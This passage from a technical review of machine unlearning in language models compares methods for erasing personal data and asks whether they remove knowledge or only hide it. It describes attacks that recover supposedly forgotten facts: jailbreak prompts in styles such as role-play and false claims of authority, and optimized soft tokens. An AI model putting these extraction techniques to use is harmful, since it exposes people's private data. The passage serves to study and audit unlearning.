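They tested this on BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, after fine-tuning it on the Enron emails. Their measure of leakage for phone numbers is

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one),

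where the rank is the true number's position when the model orders all the possibilities from most to least probable. Switching off 200 of the 36,864 neurons reduced the average exposure of 20 memorized numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. In other words, a typical number went from the top 1 in 55,000 to the top 1 in 880. That is a real improvement, but a model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, which puts the number merely in the top third. The side effects were small: perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts other Enron text, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

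It is doubtful that the method finds where the phone numbers are stored. Switching off 200 neurons at random reduced exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, more than half the reduction the method achieves. The protection also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. For numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training data, exposure under that prompt fell from 12.52 to 9.77, but under "My phone number is" it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96. An attacker who rephrased the request would therefore lose very little, although Wu and colleagues treat the decrease under every prompt as a sign of robustness. When they switched off 2,000 neurons to protect 1,000 phone numbers, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81. They accept that the method suits a handful of leaks and does poorly on large batches.

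### Related facts and chosen directions

A model may also infer a forgotten fact from related facts it retains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), give the example of a model that has unlearned that a patient, John, has diabetes, but can infer the diagnosis because it retains the fact that he needs regular insulin. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn* (EMNLP 2025), use the term "superficial unlearning" for both the failure to erase such connected knowledge and the loss of unrelated knowledge.

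To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented 12 people and wrote pairs of facts about them in which one fact implied the other. A Llama 2 model trained on both facts forgot the target facts less completely under gradient ascent than a model trained on the target facts alone. They take this as evidence that the model reconstructs forgotten facts, but the extra training on the same people could also have made the target facts harder to remove.

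Their method needs no list of related facts. It relies on the observation that facts which imply each other tend to have similar gradients, so unlearning one partly unlearns the other. The developer first runs an ordinary unlearning method, which moves the weights from θ₀ by some vector v, and then goes further along the same line:

θ = θ₀ + (1 + α)v.

Suppose v has length 1, and its similarity is 0.6 with a related fact's gradient and 0.1 with an unrelated fact's. Then v moves the weights 0.6 along the first gradient and 0.1 along the second. With α = 0.5, those distances become 0.9 and 0.15. Related facts get most of the extra forgetting, but unrelated facts get a little too, which may be why a large α made gradient ascent's results worse. Wang and colleagues report in their preprint that, with 1% of TOFU to forget, the extra step brought the results of a KL-based method like Chen and Yang's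 close to those of a retrained model, with little loss of general ability. With 10% to forget, it didn't improve that method and helped the others only slightly.

TOFU is an odd benchmark for testing this, because its forget sets contain all the data about each chosen author, so nothing like a page about John's insulin remains in the retain set. If such a page did remain, a retrained model might also infer his diabetes, just as it might print Petrak's number from a business directory. Blocking the inference would protect John, but the model would then not meet Wang and colleagues' standard, which is to be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

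Wang and colleagues widen the target, but Wen, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to narrow it in *Lock on Target! Precision Unlearning via Directional Control* (Findings of EMNLP 2025). Their method, DOGE, selects the forget examples that differ most from the retain set, averages the model's last-token activations over them, and subtracts the same average for the retain set. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction u that should separate what the model must forget from what it must keep. During training, DOGE doubles the part of each activation that lies along u for forget examples and deletes that part for a random half of the retain examples. If u is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (6, 4) for a forget example and (0, 4) for one of these retain examples. Training then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, as in earlier methods, with the aim of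 confining the damage to u.

Wen and colleagues tested DOGE on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 5% of the TOFU dataset as the data to be forgotten. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the correct answers.

| Version | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 99.5 | 89.6 |
| Retrained | 39.2 | 98.9 | 89.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.5 | 73.7 | 19.9 |
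| Negative preference optimization | 64.3 | 86.0 | 22.0 |
| Scrambled activations (RMU) | 44.9 | 77.8 | 21.7 |
| DOGE | 50.5 | 52.9 | 19.8 |

The results only partly support their conclusion that DOGE erases its target precisely. DOGE reduced the probability of the correct forget-set answers more than any other method, from 99.0% to 30.4%. But its ROUGE score on the retain set is the lowest in the table and hardly higher than its score on the forget set, so the model answers questions about authors it should remember almost as badly as questions about authors it should forget. Every method also made the model lose most of its world facts, which suggests that the training settings were too harsh for all of them. DOGE did better on a benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where accuracy fell from 46.0% to 24.9%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge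 fell only from 63.8% to 61.6%.

*UNBIND* (2026), which studies models that write code, offers a possible reason for such mixed results. A direction that separates two groups of examples describes how the groups differ, but moving along it does not necessarily make the unwanted token less probable. The method therefore uses one direction to detect the target and another, computed from the gradient of the target token's loss, to suppress it.

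*Direct Token Optimization* (Lee, Liu and Xiong, Findings of ACL 2026) also works on individual tokens. Gradient ascent on Petrak's whole page makes "Violin repairs by appointment" less probable along with her number, although only the number is private. Lee and colleagues apply the unlearning loss only to the target tokens and add a term that preserves the model's behaviour on the rest. They report forget quality up to 16.8 times that of the latest rival methods, with comparable general ability.

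## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

Suppose a developer applies one of these methods and the model stops giving out Nora Petrak's phone number. One view is that the model has forgotten enough, because Petrak's complaint was that strangers could get her number by asking. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression. A stricter view is that the model has forgotten the number only if nobody can recover it by rewording the question or working on the weights directly.

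The practical difference between these views depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict users to typed questions and filter the replies. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can inspect them, alter them or train them further. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity is closer to the stricter view, since it covers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

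### Reading the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (EMNLP 2025), hold the stricter view and look for the knowledge inside the model. They start with the neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a fixed vector of weights, v, which it multiplies by its activation, m, and adds to the layer's output:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

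Multiplying one of these vectors by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron makes the model more likely to write. For a vector about Harry Potter, they include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

The 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and OLMo each contain 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector without changing any other weights. They kept the vector only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 "concept vectors", 105 in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo.

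Unlearning hardly altered the vectors. After gradient ascent on Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The overlap between the old and new lists of top tokens was 0.988, so about one token in each list of 200 changed. The model's answers changed far more. Their word overlap with the original answers was only 0.347 for questions about the target concepts, and almost as low, at 0.377, for unrelated questions.

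When Hong and colleagues damaged the concept vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to attack. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, worked on the unlearned models by raising the activations of the concept vectors again. In an earlier paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues found that putting the original vectors back into an unlearned model recovered almost none of its old output, whereas restoring the activations in the last two or three layers recovered most of it.

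This is good evidence that the methods mainly change when a model uses its stored knowledge. The jailbreak results matter more here than the similarity score. A vector that nothing activates has no effect on the output, so the score alone would not show that anyone can recover the knowledge.

It is less clear how far the result extends to personal data. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with an identifiable vector, and they acknowledge that such a vector may hold only part of the model's knowledge. They treat changing it as a minimum requirement for unlearning. A phone number probably has no vector that a reader could recognize from a list of tokens, so this test would be hard to run for Petrak. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined neurons, in public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They concluded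 that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Obfuscation and flattened answers

Someone without the weights has to rely on questions. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (EMNLP 2025), use them to separate unlearning from obfuscation, which covers knowledge with wrong or irrelevant answers. They measure a model's uncertainty about a fact by the entropy of its answers:

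H = − Σ P(y) log P(y), summed over the possible answers y.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. Under the paper's definition, a model has unlearned a fact if its entropy is about the same as that of a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation leaves the entropy lower, because it moves probability from the right answer to a limited number of wrong ones.

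Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a historian born in Rantzau. Suppose that, after training on false passages, a model gives probabilities of 30% each to Berlin, Vienna and Geneva as his birthplace, and 10% to Rantzau. The entropy of this distribution is 1.31, using natural logarithms, compared with 3.91 if the model gave 50 towns equal probability. If someone asks where Wattenbach was born, the model will usually name a wrong city. But if a multiple-choice question offers Rantzau and four towns that the false passages never mentioned, the model gives probability only to Rantzau.

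Sun and colleagues propose a method called DF-MCQ, which trains the model to have no preference among the options. The model being changed first writes passages about the person, from which it generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then minimizes

L = Σ KL(new ‖ equal) over questions about the person + Σ KL(new ‖ original) over questions about other people,

where "equal" means the same probability for every option. With five options, the divergence for a question about the person is ln 5 − H. It reaches zero when H is 1.61, so the training has a natural stopping point, which the divergence that Chen and Yang used on their forget set lacks. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, and training takes about 15 minutes on one chip for two people.

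They tested DF-MCQ on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The targets to be forgotten were ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time. They compared it with WHP⁺, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people, with those people's names replaced by the target's. All figures in the table except the entropy are percentages.

| Measure | Original | WHP⁺ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
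| Open questions: overlap with the right answer | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Open questions: refusals | 0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| True statements: model says yes | 100 | 100 | 77.6 |
| False statements absent from WHP⁺ training: model says no | 52.3 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Multiple choice: accuracy | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Multiple choice: entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Multiple choice on related facts to keep: accuracy | 76.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 |

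The multiple-choice accuracy is the best evidence that WHP⁺ leaves knowledge behind, since guessing would give 20%. But results for individual people are noisy, and for one pair WHP⁺ raised accuracy from 48.7% to 71.8%. The yes-no questions are weaker evidence. The model said yes to every statement about a target, true or false, so its perfect score on the true ones doesn't show that it retained knowledge.

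DF-MCQ comes much closer to chance, but two of its best results partly reflect how Sun and colleagues trained it. The training directly maximizes the multiple-choice entropy. They also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, which makes a high refusal rate less surprising. The yes-no questions are a fairer test because their format differs from the training. The model answered yes to 77.6% of the true statements and 65.5% of the false ones in the table. That gap might be a trace of the original knowledge or just chance, since there were only 23 true statements.

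The experiment also doesn't match the definition, because it compares DF-MCQ with maximum uncertainty rather than with a model trained without the fact. A model that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach would probably still favour a German-speaking birthplace over New York. Sun and colleagues accept that names can suggest nationalities, and they see "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning. They argue that obfuscation with enough different false answers would eventually remove the knowledge too.

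Some researchers treat refusal as a sign of unlearning because a well-trained assistant should say when it does not know something. But *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, warns that refusal can conceal intact knowledge. Refusal may also reveal what someone wanted removed, for example if a model can describe all of a person's colleagues but reports having no information about that person. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) studies this kind of exposure, which tests of whether a model still gives the answer do not cover.

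A model may also reach a forgotten answer through connected facts, which FaithUn, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests for. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that maps the chains of reasoning leading to a forgotten fact and looks for the smallest set of links whose removal breaks every chain. For instance, if a patient's prescription and clinic both point to a diagnosis only through one intermediate fact, unlearning that fact breaks both chains. Like Wang and colleagues' method, this one may remove more than retraining would.

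### Recovering invented authors

TOFU lets researchers test under controlled conditions whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered. It contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers, so a model can learn their biographies only from this dataset. It also takes little compute to train a reference model on only the authors that the unlearned model should retain.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, ran such a test in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on all 200 authors and then applied several unlearning methods to it. They attacked the four methods that change the weights, using the version of the task in which the model has to forget two authors, or 40 questions. Another language model wrote the attacks in eight styles, including role-play, false claims of authority, hypothetical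 framing and text to complete, and revised the ones that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified version | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
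| RMU, which scrambles activations | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. A value near 1 means the test found hardly any difference, but with only 40 questions, the test can easily miss a difference. It also compares the probabilities that the models give to right and wrong answers, which can be similar even when the models write different replies. This may explain why a simple attack, asking again with an instruction to give the full factual answer, succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases.

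Some replies leave little doubt that the models retained some of the training text. One unlearned model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Another correctly named the Prix Goncourt as an author's award. Gupta and colleagues' most prominent example is weaker evidence, because the model named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name.

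The overall rates are harder to trust. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. In one of these, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, but the dataset lists a florist and a game developer. The answer still scored 0.739, so a moderately higher threshold would not have corrected the error. In the third case, a correct disclosure scored only 0.190 and was not counted as a leak. Gupta and colleagues point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with word overlap (0.924), but this offers limited reassurance because a false answer phrased like the true one also has a high word overlap.

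More seriously, they give no recovery rate for a model that was never trained on the two authors. The 87.5% appears to come from the model trained on all the authors, before any unlearning. A model never trained on the two would also invent fluent biographies, and the judge would presumably count some of its answers as leaks. If that model scored 5%, negative preference optimization would have removed only about 18% of the difference that training made, but if it scored 60%, the method would have removed more than half. Measuring forget quality already requires a reference model trained without these authors, so this check would have been easy to add.

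When Gupta and colleagues asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, only 2.95% of replies counted as leaks. They measured leaks differently here, by word overlap, so this figure can't be compared with the attack results. They acknowledge that they studied one small model and one synthetic dataset, and that real deletion requests would involve messier and more repetitive data.

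### When a successful attack proves nothing

Even a correct answer isn't always evidence that the model kept it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), demonstrate this with a powerful attack that earlier researchers had used to expose failed unlearning. A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. Someone who has the weights can skip the words and add vectors of their own, called soft tokens, after the question. The attacker adjusts these vectors step by step to maximize

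P(target answer | question, soft tokens),

which requires knowing the target answer in advance.

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on TOFU with two models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and seven unlearning methods. They counted how many soft tokens it took to produce each answer. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 when the model had trained on the authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, and 3.07 for a model that had never trained on them. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the numbers varied so much between answers that the comparison could have missed a modest effect. More decisively, a further experiment found that a single soft token could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400, although no model had learned those strings from its training data.

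The information must therefore have come from the attacker. In models of this size, a soft token consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A random 150-character string drawn from 94 symbols contains only about 983 bits, so the prompt has ample room to encode the answer. Luo and colleagues raised a similar problem with email addresses, where the prompt often already contained most of the target.

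This objection does not apply to the comparison of concept vectors by Hong and colleagues, which uses no prompt. The multiple-choice test by Sun and colleagues does put the right answer in the prompt, but alongside wrong ones, so guessing gives a known baseline of 20%. Gupta and colleagues used ordinary text written by a model that had not trained on TOFU, and the attacks printed in their paper do not contain the answers. The broader criticism still applies to their study, because only a comparison with a model that never trained on TOFU's authors can show how much of the attacks' success depends on retained knowledge.

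Automatically searched text falls somewhere in between. LURK, a 2025 framework, adds generated suffixes to questions about Harry Potter and reports that supposedly unlearned models still reveal details of the books. Chen and colleagues think that attacks built from ordinary tokens may suit audits better than soft tokens because such attacks are weaker. But they take a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether they can extract a specific passage.

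Chen and colleagues found that a public model trained to forget Harry Potter revealed all the supposedly unlearned information in its chat format when they reworded the questions by hand. They also cite other researchers who restored unlearned information by training a model further on unrelated data. Such data cannot supply the missing answers, so recovering the information this way is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.
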